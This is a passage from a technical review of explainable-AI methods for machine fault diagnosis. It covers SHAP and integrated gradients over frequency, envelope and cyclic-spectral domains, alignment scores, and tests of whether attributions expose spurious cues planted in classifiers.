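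*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) applies the same idea to LRP. After relevance reaches the waveform, one more layer redistributes it to frequencies or to points in a time-frequency map.

The components $z_k$ are complex numbers, whereas the usual formula for integrated gradients takes real inputs. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend it to complex ones. If $z_k=p_k+iq_k$ and the reference is $z'_k=p'_k+iq'_k$, the score is

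$$\phi_k=\int_0^1\Big[(p_k-p'_k)\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial p_k}+(q_k-q'_k)\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial q_k}\Big]dt$$

with the derivatives taken along the straight line from reference to recording. The scores still add up to the difference between the two outputs. The result holds for any transform that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse.

### Four domains for SHAP

In fault diagnosis, researchers have mostly combined domain mappings with SHAP. The SHEP paper credits the 2023 frequency and time-frequency versions to Nico Herwig and Pietro Borghesani, and the envelope version to Decker and colleagues. Chen and colleagues added the cyclic-spectral version in *CS-SHAP*. The table uses the SHEP paper's definitions.

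| Domain | What receives a score | Residual | What an engineer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Power at each frequency | Phase at each frequency | Gear mesh frequency and its sidebands; measured resonances |
| Time-frequency | Power at each frequency and moment | Phase at each point of the map | Timing of bursts, and the band they occupy |
| Envelope | Power at each modulation frequency | Instantaneous phase, mean amplitude, phase of the envelope spectrum | BPFO, BPFI, twice the ball spin frequency, sideband spacing |
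| Cyclic-spectral | Power at each pair of carrier and modulation frequency | Phase of the short-time spectrum and of its transform over time | Impact rates within each carrier band |

The envelope row differs slightly from the mapping of Decker and colleagues, who keep the mean amplitude and the phase of the envelope spectrum in $z$. Their version gives the overall vibration level its own score, at zero frequency.

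Using power instead of complex components also affects which attribution methods work. The SHEP paper describes gradient-based methods as incompatible with domain transforms that disrupt gradients. Rebuilding a signal from its power can disrupt them because it requires a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. The inverse that Decker and colleagues used is linear and has no such point, and they applied integrated gradients without difficulty.

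The SHEP paper's feature counts suggest that it also treats the residual differently. In the frequency domain, 1,001 points in groups of three make 334 groups, but the paper lists 335 features. In the envelope domain, it lists 124 features for 120 points. Each part of the residual is apparently one additional feature, which the method exchanges as a whole.

### Carrier and modulation in one map

The frequency version of the attribution shows the carrier that a network uses, and the envelope version shows the modulation. Neither shows which modulation belongs to which carrier. This matters when, for example, a gearbox and a damaged bearing excite different resonances.

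The cyclic-spectral transform of Chen and colleagues starts from the short-time spectrum that underlies a spectrogram, with a sliding window $w$:

$$S(f,t)=\int x(\tau)\,w(\tau-t)\,e^{-2\pi i f\tau}\,d\tau$$

The squared magnitude $|S(f,t)|^2$ is the energy near frequency $f$ around time $t$. If impacts excite a resonance at $f_c$, the energy near $f_c$ rises and falls at the impact rate $f_m$. It can be written approximately as a product $G(f)\,p(t)$, in which $G$ is largest at $f_c$ and $p$ repeats $f_m$ times a second. A function that repeats at $f_m$ is a sum of waves at multiples of $f_m$, with coefficients $p_n$. A second Fourier transform, this time over $t$, picks them out:

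$$C(f,\alpha)=\int|S(f,t)|^2\,e^{-2\pi i\alpha t}\,dt\;\approx\;G(f)\sum_n p_n\,\delta(\alpha-n f_m)$$

The map therefore peaks at carrier frequency $f_c$ and modulation frequencies $0, f_m, 2f_m$ and so on. The CWRU outer-race fault should produce a peak at a carrier frequency of 2,870 Hz and a modulation frequency of 107.55 Hz. The scores apply to $|C(f,\alpha)|^2$.

To return to a waveform, the method attaches the stored phase of $C$ and inverts the second transform to recover $|S|^2$. It then takes the square root, attaches the stored phase of $S$ and inverts the short-time transform.

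As in a spectrogram, the window must be shorter than the interval between impacts, but a short window makes the carrier frequency less precise. In the SHEP experiments on simulated signals, 2,000 samples at 10,000 per second become a map of 26 carrier frequencies by 103 modulation frequencies, spaced about 200 Hz and 5 Hz apart. On CWRU recordings at 12,000 samples per second, the same settings would space the map's carrier frequencies 240 Hz apart. The inner-race carrier at 2.74 kHz and the outer-race carrier at 2.87 kHz differ by 130 Hz, so the map would barely separate them.

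### The cost of SHAP and a shortcut

With small patches, the cyclic-spectral map of one simulated recording has 912 features. Exact SHAP would need to evaluate $2^{912}$ subsets. Practical versions draw a few random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order and average the change in output from each feature. This is still slow because they repeat every step for each background recording.

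SHEP reduces the work in two ways. Neighbouring points share one score as a patch, which lowers the number of features. The method then evaluates each feature $i$ in only two situations. One removes it from the full recording by replacing it with values from background recordings, and the other adds it to background recordings that contain nothing else from the original. In the notation of the SHAP formula, with $U$ the set of all features,

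$$\phi_i^{\text{SHEP}}=\tfrac12\big[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Addition captures the effect of energy that the recording lacks, such as a peak at BPFI whose absence helps to rule out an inner-race fault. Removal mainly captures the effect of energy that is present, and the simple masking and scaling methods that the SHEP paper uses for comparison detect only that effect.

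The paper reports how long it took to explain one simulated recording. The smallest patches cover 1 to 5 points, and the largest 16 to 80.

| Domain | Features, small patches | SHEP, small patches | SHAP, small patches | SHEP, large patches | SHAP, large patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 335 | 11.6 s | 61.3 s | 0.4 s | 18.2 s |
| Envelope | 124 | 2.4 s | 23.4 s | 0.2 s | 18.5 s |
| Time-frequency | 1,067 | 162.5 s | 783.9 s | 3.6 s | 46.9 s |
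| Cyclic-spectral | 912 | 130.2 s | 656.9 s | 3.4 s | 50.6 s |

At the finest resolution, SHEP is about five to ten times faster, but a cyclic-spectral explanation still takes over two minutes. Large patches reduce this to a few seconds, but they can merge frequencies that fault diagnosis needs to separate. The points of a CWRU envelope spectrum are 6 Hz apart, so a patch of 16 points spans 96 Hz. If the patches start at zero, BPFO at about 108 Hz and BPFI at about 162 Hz fall in the same patch, and the attribution cannot distinguish them.

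Chen and colleagues measured how well SHEP reproduces SHAP by computing the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for proportional sets and 0 for unrelated ones. Most values were above 0.8 on the CWRU and gearbox recordings, much higher than those for masking and scaling. Similarity was higher with larger patches and lower for the two-dimensional maps. The SHAP scores were themselves approximated using five random orders. Even close agreement with SHAP doesn't establish that either method describes the network correctly.

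SHEP and exact SHAP give the same attributions when there are two features. With three or more, SHEP skips the cases where only some of the other features are present, which can matter when a fault leaves redundant evidence. For example, a network might report an outer-race fault whenever at least two of the first three multiples of BPFO are present. Exact SHAP gives each multiple a third of the credit, but SHEP gives each zero, because removing one multiple still leaves the two needed to report the fault, and adding one to an empty background isn't enough.

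### Two alignment scores

An attribution over the envelope spectrum can be compared with the predicted frequencies by eye, but Decker and colleagues wanted a number. They take the set $\mathcal I$ of all spectral points near BPFO or one of its first ten harmonics, allowing a deviation of 2%. Their first alignment score, the informative attribution share (IAS), is the fraction of the total attribution in this set:

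$$\text{IAS}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

Many small scores elsewhere can make this fraction tiny even when the largest scores are all at BPFO. The informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR) therefore squares the scores, so that large ones count for more, and gives the result in decibels:

$$\text{ISNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin\mathcal I}\phi_i^2}$$

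In the following example, BPFO always scores 0.4 and its second multiple 0.2. Only the rest of the attribution changes.

| Attribution elsewhere | IAS | ISNR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points at 0.1 | 60% | 7 dB |
| 40 points at 0.01 | 60% | 17 dB |
| 400 points at 0.01 | 13% | 7 dB |

The first two attributions have the same IAS, but the second has no rival peak and its ISNR is 10 dB higher. The third also has no rival peak, but its ISNR is the same as the first's because the noise is spread over so many points. Reporting both IAS and ISNR helps to distinguish a strong competing cue from diffuse noise.

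Each score describes a single decision, so Decker and colleagues average them over many recordings to characterise a model. They also discard the sign of the attribution, so a network that counts energy at BPFO *against* an outer-race fault can score as well as one that uses it correctly. A plot of the signed values would reveal the error.

The score expected by chance depends on the range of frequencies included. For the Paderborn bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the bands around BPFO and its ten harmonics cover about 200 Hz. An attribution spread evenly over the whole envelope spectrum, up to 32 kHz, would have an IAS of 0.6% and an ISNR of −22 dB. If the spectrum stopped at 1,000 Hz, an even spread would give 20% and −6 dB. A negative ISNR can therefore be far above chance, and scores from two studies are comparable only if the ranges match.

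The 2% tolerance can also be too narrow at low speed. Decker and colleagues use quarter-second segments, so their spectral points are 4 Hz apart. At 900 revolutions per minute, BPFO is 45.8 Hz and the tolerance band runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz. The nearest points, at 44 and 48 Hz, are both outside it. Unless the software uses the nearest point instead, the score omits BPFO itself and includes only its multiples.

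### What a fixed phase can hide

The envelope mapping keeps the instantaneous phase $\psi$ fixed. While the structure rings at 2,870 Hz, $\psi$ advances by 2,870 cycles a second. The attribution method changes only the amplitude, so every altered signal rings at the same frequency as the original. The method therefore doesn't test how the classifier would respond to a machine with a different resonance.

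This could conceal a rig-specific cue completely. Consider a detector that ignores rhythm and reports a fault whenever the vibration energy near 2,870 Hz is high. If its frequency band is wide enough to pass the bursts, its output for an altered amplitude $A'$ is proportional to

$$\int A'(t)^2\,dt\;\propto\;\sum_k|z'_k|^2$$

because a signal's energy can be added up over time or over frequency with the same result. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero then gives each component the score $|z_k|^2$, up to a constant. The attribution is a copy of the recording's own envelope spectrum, and in a faulty recording that spectrum has peaks at BPFO.

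The effect on the alignment score can be large. For noise-free impacts at 107.55 Hz, with ringing that decays with a time constant of 1 ms, BPFO and its ten harmonics contain about 70% of $\sum_k|z_k|^2$, and most of the rest is at zero frequency. A detector that does not use impact rates would therefore have an IAS of about 70%.

The result changes if the detector measures average amplitude instead of energy. Kechris and colleagues analysed a small network of this kind with three parts: one filter, a step that sets negative values to zero, and an average over time. For a sine wave of amplitude $a$, its output is $ab/\pi$, where $b$ is the filter's gain at that frequency. When the amplitude varies slowly, the output depends only on the mean amplitude. Decker and colleagues' mapping then places all the attribution at zero frequency and the IAS is zero, which correctly flags the detector.

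The cyclic-spectral map does the opposite because it transforms the squared magnitude, and at $\alpha=0$ the transform is the total energy in each carrier band. Scores at a modulation frequency of zero therefore expose the energy detector, while the average-amplitude detector may have scores at BPFO. Peaks at BPFO in both maps are better evidence that a network uses rhythm than a peak in only one, although a network that measures level in some other way could still produce both.

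A more direct test is to change the part that the mapping holds fixed. An engineer can keep the amplitude of a recording and shift its carrier by $\Delta$ hertz:

$$x_\Delta(t)=A(t)\cos\big(\psi(t)+2\pi\Delta t\big)$$

Shifting the resonance changes the frequency at which each impact rings but not the rate at which impacts arrive. If a shift of a few hundred hertz changes the diagnosis, the network depends on that machine's resonance, whether or not it also uses the impact rate.

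The phase can also contain information about rhythm. In a noisy recording, it follows the background noise between impacts and jumps to the resonance during them. A signal with flat amplitude but the original phase would therefore still contain some trace of when the impacts happened. If a network uses this trace, the envelope scores will understate how much it relies on rhythm.

### Unfamiliar signals and the choice of reference

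A mapping must return the original recording when nothing has changed, but a changed $z$ combined with the old $r$ may not correspond to any signal a machine could produce. Suppose an attribution method keeps the envelope's component at BPFO, 107.55 Hz, and sets the envelope's mean to zero. The "amplitude" then swings between positive and negative values. Because a real amplitude is never negative, the true envelope of the rebuilt signal is the absolute value of this wave, which peaks twice per cycle. The network therefore receives modulation at 215.1 Hz instead of the intended 107.55 Hz.

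The cyclic-spectral version has a similar weakness, because altering a map can produce negative energies, and the next step takes a square root, which is not real for negative values. SHAP and SHEP also combine parts of different recordings, for example the envelope of a healthy bearing with the phase of a damaged one. The network's output may then change more because the hybrid is unusual than because the exchanged part is important.

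Integrated gradients with a zero reference avoids hybrids in the envelope mapping. The mapping's inverse is linear, so every point on the path is the same recording at a lower volume. But if the developers scaled every training segment to the same peak value, very quiet recordings are also unlike the training data.

The choice of reference matters here as much as it does for raw waveforms. SHEP uses five background recordings from each class, so its scores explain the difference from an average over all diagnoses. Kechris and colleagues point out that a mapping also lets us build a reference by filtering selected components out of the recording itself. For a bearing, the reference could be the same recording without its BPFO modulation, which isolates that feature and keeps the machine, sensor and background noise the same.

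### Methods for other time series

Researchers who work on audio and medical signals have also developed frequency explanations. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) masks random sets of frequencies and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output when it is applied. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it has to run the network many times.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) explain in *FLEXtime* that setting a frequency to zero can introduce artefacts. Zeroing also removes only content that coincides with a point of the Fourier transform. A tone at 105.9 Hz in a CWRU segment would fall between two points and leak into several. *FLEXtime* therefore splits the signal with a bank of band-pass filters and adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for each band until a small share of the bands, typically 5 to 15%, is enough to reproduce the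 prediction. For a vibration signal, these bands can locate the carrier but do not reveal the modulation. Kechris and colleagues' comparison of seven explanation methods for time series covers several domains, including frequency, time-frequency and wavelet, but not the envelope or cyclic-spectral domain.

Some evidence from outside fault diagnosis suggests that moving to the frequency domain makes attributions more faithful. Kechris and colleagues explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequency components with the highest scores changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of time samples. The comparison somewhat favours frequencies, because removing one component alters every sample of the signal. In one recording where the estimate was far off, the scores fell on frequencies unrelated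 to the heart, such as those of wrist movement. An engineer would want to find this kind of spurious cue in a fault classifier. Kechris and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen domain can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

Another option is to give the network frequencies from the start. Herwig, Borghesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection with Neural Networks for Gear Condition Monitoring*, resampled gear vibration to 100 points per shaft turn, averaged the turns and used the resulting spectrum of about 50 shaft orders as the network's input. The input gear has 19 teeth, so the mesh frequency is the 19th order, and ordinary SHAP values can be read directly at that order. This approach needs no inverse mapping or residual, but averaging over whole turns limits what the network can detect because it suppresses everything that does not repeat with the shaft.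 An outer-race defect with an order of 3.585, for example, would largely disappear from the input.

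## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Attribution scores can be wrong even in a readable domain. Recordings from real machines rarely reveal such errors, because nobody knows exactly which features the classifier uses. Some researchers have therefore constructed data in which they choose the features that separate the classes. If an attribution marks a feature that all the classes share, either the network responds to that useless feature or the attribution is wrong.

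### A clipped sine sweep

Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, simulated a machine running up to speed. The main component of their signal is a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, like the once-per-turn vibration of an accelerating shaft. They clipped this wave at 0.7 and −0.7 in one class and left it intact in the other. They also added the same two tones to both classes, at higher, constant frequencies like those of housing resonances.

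Clipping creates energy at multiples of the sweep's frequency. If the sine has an amplitude of 1, symmetric clipping at 0.7 produces only odd multiples, and the third has an amplitude of about 0.11. It also lowers the fundamental, the component at the sweep's own frequency, to about 0.81. A classifier could use either the multiples or the level of the fundamental. Mey and Neufeld describe the fundamental as stronger in the clipped class, perhaps because they rescaled the signals. If they did so after adding the constant tones, the tones would also differ slightly in level between the classes and would give the classifier some information.

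They computed spectra of short sections and stacked them into maps with shaft speed on one axis and either frequency or order on the other. Components tied to the shaft slant across a frequency map while resonances run straight, and an order map reverses this pattern. A small convolutional network classified both versions with 100% accuracy.

Such a confident network is a problem for Grad-CAM, because the gradients it relies on nearly vanish when the output is almost certain. Mey and Neufeld avoided this by training the network towards targets of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1.

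They also adapted LIME to explain the whole dataset at once. Their Global LIME replaces a band of the spectrum in one class with the same band from the other class and measures how the output changes. The result depended heavily on the number of bands, so they averaged over several choices. The table compares Global LIME with Grad-CAM and the basic version of LRP.

| Method | Multiples created by clipping | Shared constant tones | Explains single samples |
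|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Marked in the clipped class | Unmarked | Yes, but marks seemingly empty regions in the unclipped class |
| LRP | Marked in the clipped class, more of them than by Grad-CAM | Marked in both classes | Yes |
| Global LIME | Marked as one broad band in both classes | Unmarked | No |

Mey and Neufeld wanted a method that would mark what differs between the classes, leave out what does not, and explain individual samples. None of the methods did all three. The LRP maps looked much like the input with its faint parts brightened, which may be partly due to the logarithmic colour scale.

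Most of the problems came from the unclipped class, which is distinguished mainly by its missing multiples. LRP assigns no relevance to inputs that are zero, so it cannot mark a missing component. It has to assign the relevance to components that are present, and the constant tones are among the few available.

Grad-CAM's marks in empty regions of the spectrum may be less wrong than they look, because a clipped sine has harmonics at high frequencies and their absence can be real evidence that the signal was not clipped. Mey and Neufeld accept this reasoning for Global LIME, whose marks for the unclipped class also fall where the harmonics would be. Attributions for a healthy bearing are hard to judge for the same reason, since the absence of fault frequencies can also be evidence.

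### The same methods on an unbalanced motor

Mey and Neufeld then applied the three methods to recordings from a motor-driven shaft. Earlier experimenters had attached imbalances of various strengths to the shaft, and the motor's speed rose gradually during each recording. An unbalanced shaft pushes on its bearings once per turn, so the recordings should have a strong component at the first order. The network reached 99.66% accuracy on frequency spectra, compared with a previous best of 98.2%. For order spectra, the paper gives 98.49% in one place and 97.6% in another.

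Nobody knew the right explanation in advance here, but two of the methods gave conflicting results for the same network. On the frequency maps, Grad-CAM mainly marked lines that move with shaft speed. LRP mainly marked lines at constant frequency, which are resonances of the rig, and its maps for balanced and unbalanced shafts looked much alike. An engineer would conclude from the Grad-CAM maps alone that the network relies on vibration tied to shaft speed, but would suspect a rig-specific cue from the LRP maps alone.

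The sine test favours Grad-CAM in this dispute, because LRP also marked constant tones in that test that were probably of no use to the network. But on the order maps, LRP clearly marked the first and second orders, as physics predicts, while Grad-CAM showed little contrast. The order maps came from a separately trained network, so the reversal could reflect a difference between the networks or between the inputs.

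Global LIME marked most orders below 10 and bands near 14, 17 and 24. All the methods marked a large share of the input. Mey and Neufeld suggest future methods should keep high scores only for features whose removal lowers accuracy.

### Three classes of simulated impacts

Chen and colleagues tested their cyclic-spectral version of SHAP on simulated signals that more closely resemble a bearing fault. Each signal lasts 0.2 seconds and contains two trains of decaying impacts, plus random noise as strong as the impacts. One train is the same in every class.

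| Component | Carrier | Impact rate | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | All three classes |
| Healthy | Random, 1 to 4 kHz | Random, 20 to 200 Hz | Healthy signals only |
| Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | Fault 1 only |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | Fault 2 only |

They generated 5,000 signals per class and used 30% for testing. Their convolutional network took the raw waveform as input and reached 99.98% accuracy, or one error in 4,500 test signals.

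The random component in the healthy class strengthens the test, because without it a network could recognise healthy signals by their lower energy. It also makes the carrier alone insufficient to identify faults, since the random carrier falls within 50 Hz of 2.5 or 3.5 kHz in about 7% of healthy signals. A network that used only the carrier, and could not distinguish carriers within 50 Hz of each other, would mistake about 100 of the 1,500 healthy test signals for faults. One that used only the impact rate, with a tolerance of 2.5 Hz, would mistake about 80. The actual network made one error in total, so it almost certainly combined carrier and impact rate.

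Grad-CAM gave coarse results in the time domain. Standard SHAP showed when some impacts occurred but not which component mattered. In the frequency domain, SHAP assigned no importance to the shared component and attributed a healthy classification to the absence of the two fault carriers. The time-frequency version gave the same result in less detail. The envelope version recovered the impact rates and also assigned no importance to the shared component. Only the cyclic-spectral version showed carriers and rates together, and it gave the random healthy component a small positive score.

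These results fit the argument from the error rate, since frequency and envelope attributions each show half of what the network must have used. But Chen and colleagues show only one signal per class and judge the maps by eye, without counting how often the method is right on the other signals.

The result for the shared component is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every signal in this dataset contains the 1.5 kHz component, so SHAP replaces it with nearly identical values from other signals. The score would therefore be near zero even for a network that reported faults only when this component was present.

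Training also did not push the network to use the shared component, because a feature that is equally common in all classes does not help predict the label. Mains hum that occurs only in recordings of faulty machines would help, so the network could learn to rely on it. Leaving a useless component unmarked is much easier than exposing a spurious cue that the network has learned.

The simulation also does not show how the network tells the two faults apart, since they differ in both carrier and impact rate. A test signal could combine the carrier of one fault, 2.5 kHz, with the impact rate of the other, 125 Hz. The network's classification of this signal would show whether carrier or impact rate has more influence. This matters if the classifier is to be used on other machines, where the carrier may differ.

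### Models trained to rely on a planted artefact

In both simulations the designers knew what separated the classes, but they did not check directly which features the trained network used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made that check for image classifiers, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

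To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction changed. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class of an image $x$, $c$ is the artefact and $j$ is the class that contained it during training, the *spurious score* is

$$\mathrm{SC}=P\big[\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big]$$

They counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class. They then applied four gradient-based attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to both kinds of model. For a flawed model and a tagged image, the ideal attribution map marks only the tag.

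The table gives the similarity between maps in the experiments with the tag, as a range across the four methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the paper, 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
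| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Flawed and clean models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The methods usually marked the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but they also tended to raise false alarms by marking it when the model did not rely on it (second row). For dogs, the simplest method, a plain gradient, matched the ideal map better for the clean model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). So an attribution on a suspicious feature does not establish that the model uses it.

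The third row represents a user who has not thought of the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attributions do not reveal the flaw here. Their numbers are less clear-cut, since many of the similarities are weak and the maps of flawed and clean models evidently differed. But a user would need a clean model to see that difference, and someone who suspects nothing is unlikely to train one.

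Blur was harder still. None of the methods reliably indicated that a model depended on it, even for images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model.

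The median fell to 2 only when participants had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user specifies. The user therefore has to suspect the right concept first. But warnings also lowered the median for the *clean* model from 4 to 3, both among people who used TCAV and among those who saw only predictions.

### Traces that people do not notice

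In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They tested the measures on artificial attribution maps made of pure noise. On the measure for detecting a known artefact, ideal maps scored 1.000 and random maps 0.965, so a useless method could score almost as well as an ideal one.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to identify, from an attribution map alone, which kind of model had produced the map, and tested it on maps from 60 models not used in its training. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

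With integrated gradients, the scores on simple two-dimensional shapes were 0.80 when the artefact was a small square, 0.83 when it was a stripe and 0.72 when it was faint noise over the whole image. On images of three-dimensional shapes, the scores were between 0.99 and 1.00. For the noise artefact, accuracy was still 0.98 on images without the noise, from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those attribution maps that would alert a person.

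Attributions can therefore contain traces of a spurious cue that no human reader would notice, even when the cue has no particular location. However, the second classifier was trained separately for each artefact, using models that the researchers had already sorted into flawed and clean. An engineer who has one fault classifier and does not know what might be wrong with it has no such collection. The method can confirm a suspicion about mains hum if someone trains dozens of models with and without the hum, but it has not been shown to detect a cue that was absent from the second classifier's training.

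A later test of the same kind, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), built a model with a known spurious correlation and first measured how faithful each attribution method was to it. The most promising method for exposing the correlation was a variant of integrated gradients that averages squared scores over noisy copies of the input. The choice of method therefore matters, and testing faithfulness first can guide it.

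Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a way to find spurious cues without naming them first. SpRAy computes LRP-type maps for many inputs, links similar maps in a graph, and looks for clusters, each of which may represent a different way of reaching a decision. A person then inspects the clusters and judges whether the strategy behind each one makes sense.

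Their simplest dataset consists of images of small squares on plain backgrounds, and a network has to sort the images by the brightness of the square. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background also predicted the class. The network scored 97.5% on validation data with the same correlation and 51.1% on balanced test data, where guessing would give 50%.

SpRAy separated the images by background brightness almost perfectly. It did much worse when the planted cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. In the worst group, only 20% of its labels were correct. For a cue as complex as a person's gender, it gave no usable labels.

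Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same. But the clusters sometimes revealed cues that nobody had planned. SpRAy grouped microscope images of tissue by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and photographs of faces by background colour. This is some evidence that attributions can expose an unknown cue, although the study did not separately test whether the networks depended on the bar or the colour.

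### From images to vibration

Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. Their results still suggest that vibration cues confined to a small region should be easiest to find. In an image, a text tag covers a small area, while blur slightly changes a large one. Vibration cues also vary in extent, but their extent depends partly on the domain in which an engineer views them.

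| Cue | In the waveform | In the spectrum | Closest image artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | Affects every sample | A few narrow lines | Text tag |
| Sensor position or mounting | Alters the shape of every burst | Raises some broad bands and lowers others | Blur |
| Load | Alters the strength of many components | Alters many lines and bands | Blur |
| Shaft speed | Alters the time between impacts | Moves every line tied to the shaft | None |

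All these cues are practically invisible in a plot of the waveform. Hum is as conspicuous as a text tag in a spectrum, which is a good reason to explain a classifier in several domains. But changing the domain doesn't concentrate the effect of a sensor's transfer function in one place. Mey and Neufeld note that even the torque on a bearing's mounting screws can significantly change a machine's vibration. If someone tightened the screws differently for one class, an attribution might spread over the whole spectrum and look like an ordinary mixture of resonances.

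Attribution methods probably also give false alarms on fault classifiers. The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested often marked a tag that the model ignored, and LRP marked strong constant tones in the sine test. A prominent 60 Hz line in an attribution is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier relies on hum, but not proof that it does.

Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect a visible cue to compute attributions for inputs that contain it, and for the output class that it accompanied in training. In fault diagnosis, the recording plan can show which cues to suspect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* finds that deciding which features are spurious takes domain knowledge, and that standard explanation software has difficulty with complex shortcuts. An engineer who knows which bearings ran on which day, with which sensor, has an advantage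 over the participants in the user study, who were not warned.

Research on fake speech shows how to test directly for a suspected spurious cue in a one-dimensional signal. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, 2026) suspected that detectors of synthetic voices relied on the pauses around the speech, which differed between real and fake recordings in a standard dataset. They added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. For one detector, every version of this change raised the penalty score for its errors more than fortyfold.

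The test is valid only if the change leaves the legitimate evidence intact. The detectors took inputs of about four seconds, so if the software shortened the recordings after padding them, four seconds of silence at the start would have pushed out nearly all the speech. Padding at the end avoids this. The equivalent for a fault classifier would be to add mains hum to a recording of a healthy machine, since this neither adds nor removes signs of damage.

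### The missing experiment on fault recordings

A brief search of preprints found no study that plants a speed, load or sensor cue in fault recordings and checks whether attributions expose it. Most of the design for such a test can come from the image experiments. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes three training sets with increasing correlation between a shortcut and the label. Its test flips the shortcut in an image, leaves the rest unchanged and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. A larger change in models trained on the sets with stronger correlation indicates that they learned the shortcut.

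The Paderborn recordings would allow the same for shaft speed. Each bearing has 20 measurements at 1,500 revolutions per minute in the basic setting and 20 at 900. A training set could use 20 per bearing in different proportions:

| Strength of the cue | Outer-race faults, slow / fast | All other classes, slow / fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Strong | 18 / 2 | 2 / 18 |
| Complete | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 |

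The number of recordings and the set of bearings stay the same, so only the link between speed and label changes. Test recordings should come from bearings outside the training set.

A version of the spurious score would then show whether each network had learned the cue. Of the healthy bearings that a network does not call faulty at 1,500 revolutions per minute, it would count how many the network assigns to the outer-race class at 900. A change of speed can cause errors for other reasons, so the network trained without the cue provides the baseline. The same approach works for load, with the measurements at 0.1 Nm in place of those at low speed.

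To create a sensor cue, researchers could filter recordings of one class to imitate a different mounting. The advantage is that every test recording exists in two versions that differ only in the cue.

Researchers would need to train several networks at each cue strength, because training runs differ. They could then measure whether attributions mark the planted cue, how often they mark it in clean networks, and whether engineers who have not been warned reject the flawed networks. They could also check whether the alignment score falls as reliance on the cue rises, since a score that stays the same cannot serve as a warning.

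Speed is the hardest case for that score. Suppose a network trained on the complete cue reports outer-race damage only when the envelope has energy near 45.8 Hz, the BPFO at 900 revolutions per minute. For every fault it detects, the attribution could fall exactly on the characteristic frequency, and the alignment score would be excellent. But the network would miss the same damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute, where BPFO is 76.4 Hz, and only a recording at that speed would reveal the error.

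## What explanations and altered inputs show on real recordings

Nobody knows the right explanation for a recording from a real machine, but a researcher can alter the recording and see whether the diagnosis changes. Liefstingh and colleagues at the bearing manufacturer SKF did this with CWRU recordings after Grad-CAM led them to a suspicion about what their networks used.

Two convolutional networks were trained to sort spectrograms into 12 classes. The larger network has about 6.5 million adjustable parameters, over ninety times as many as the smaller one. Over ten runs with different divisions of the data, the smaller network averaged 94.6% accuracy and the larger one 97.7%. On the division used for the later tests, both networks recognised the healthy class without error. They did worst on the 14-mil and 21-mil ball defects and the 14-mil outer-race defect.

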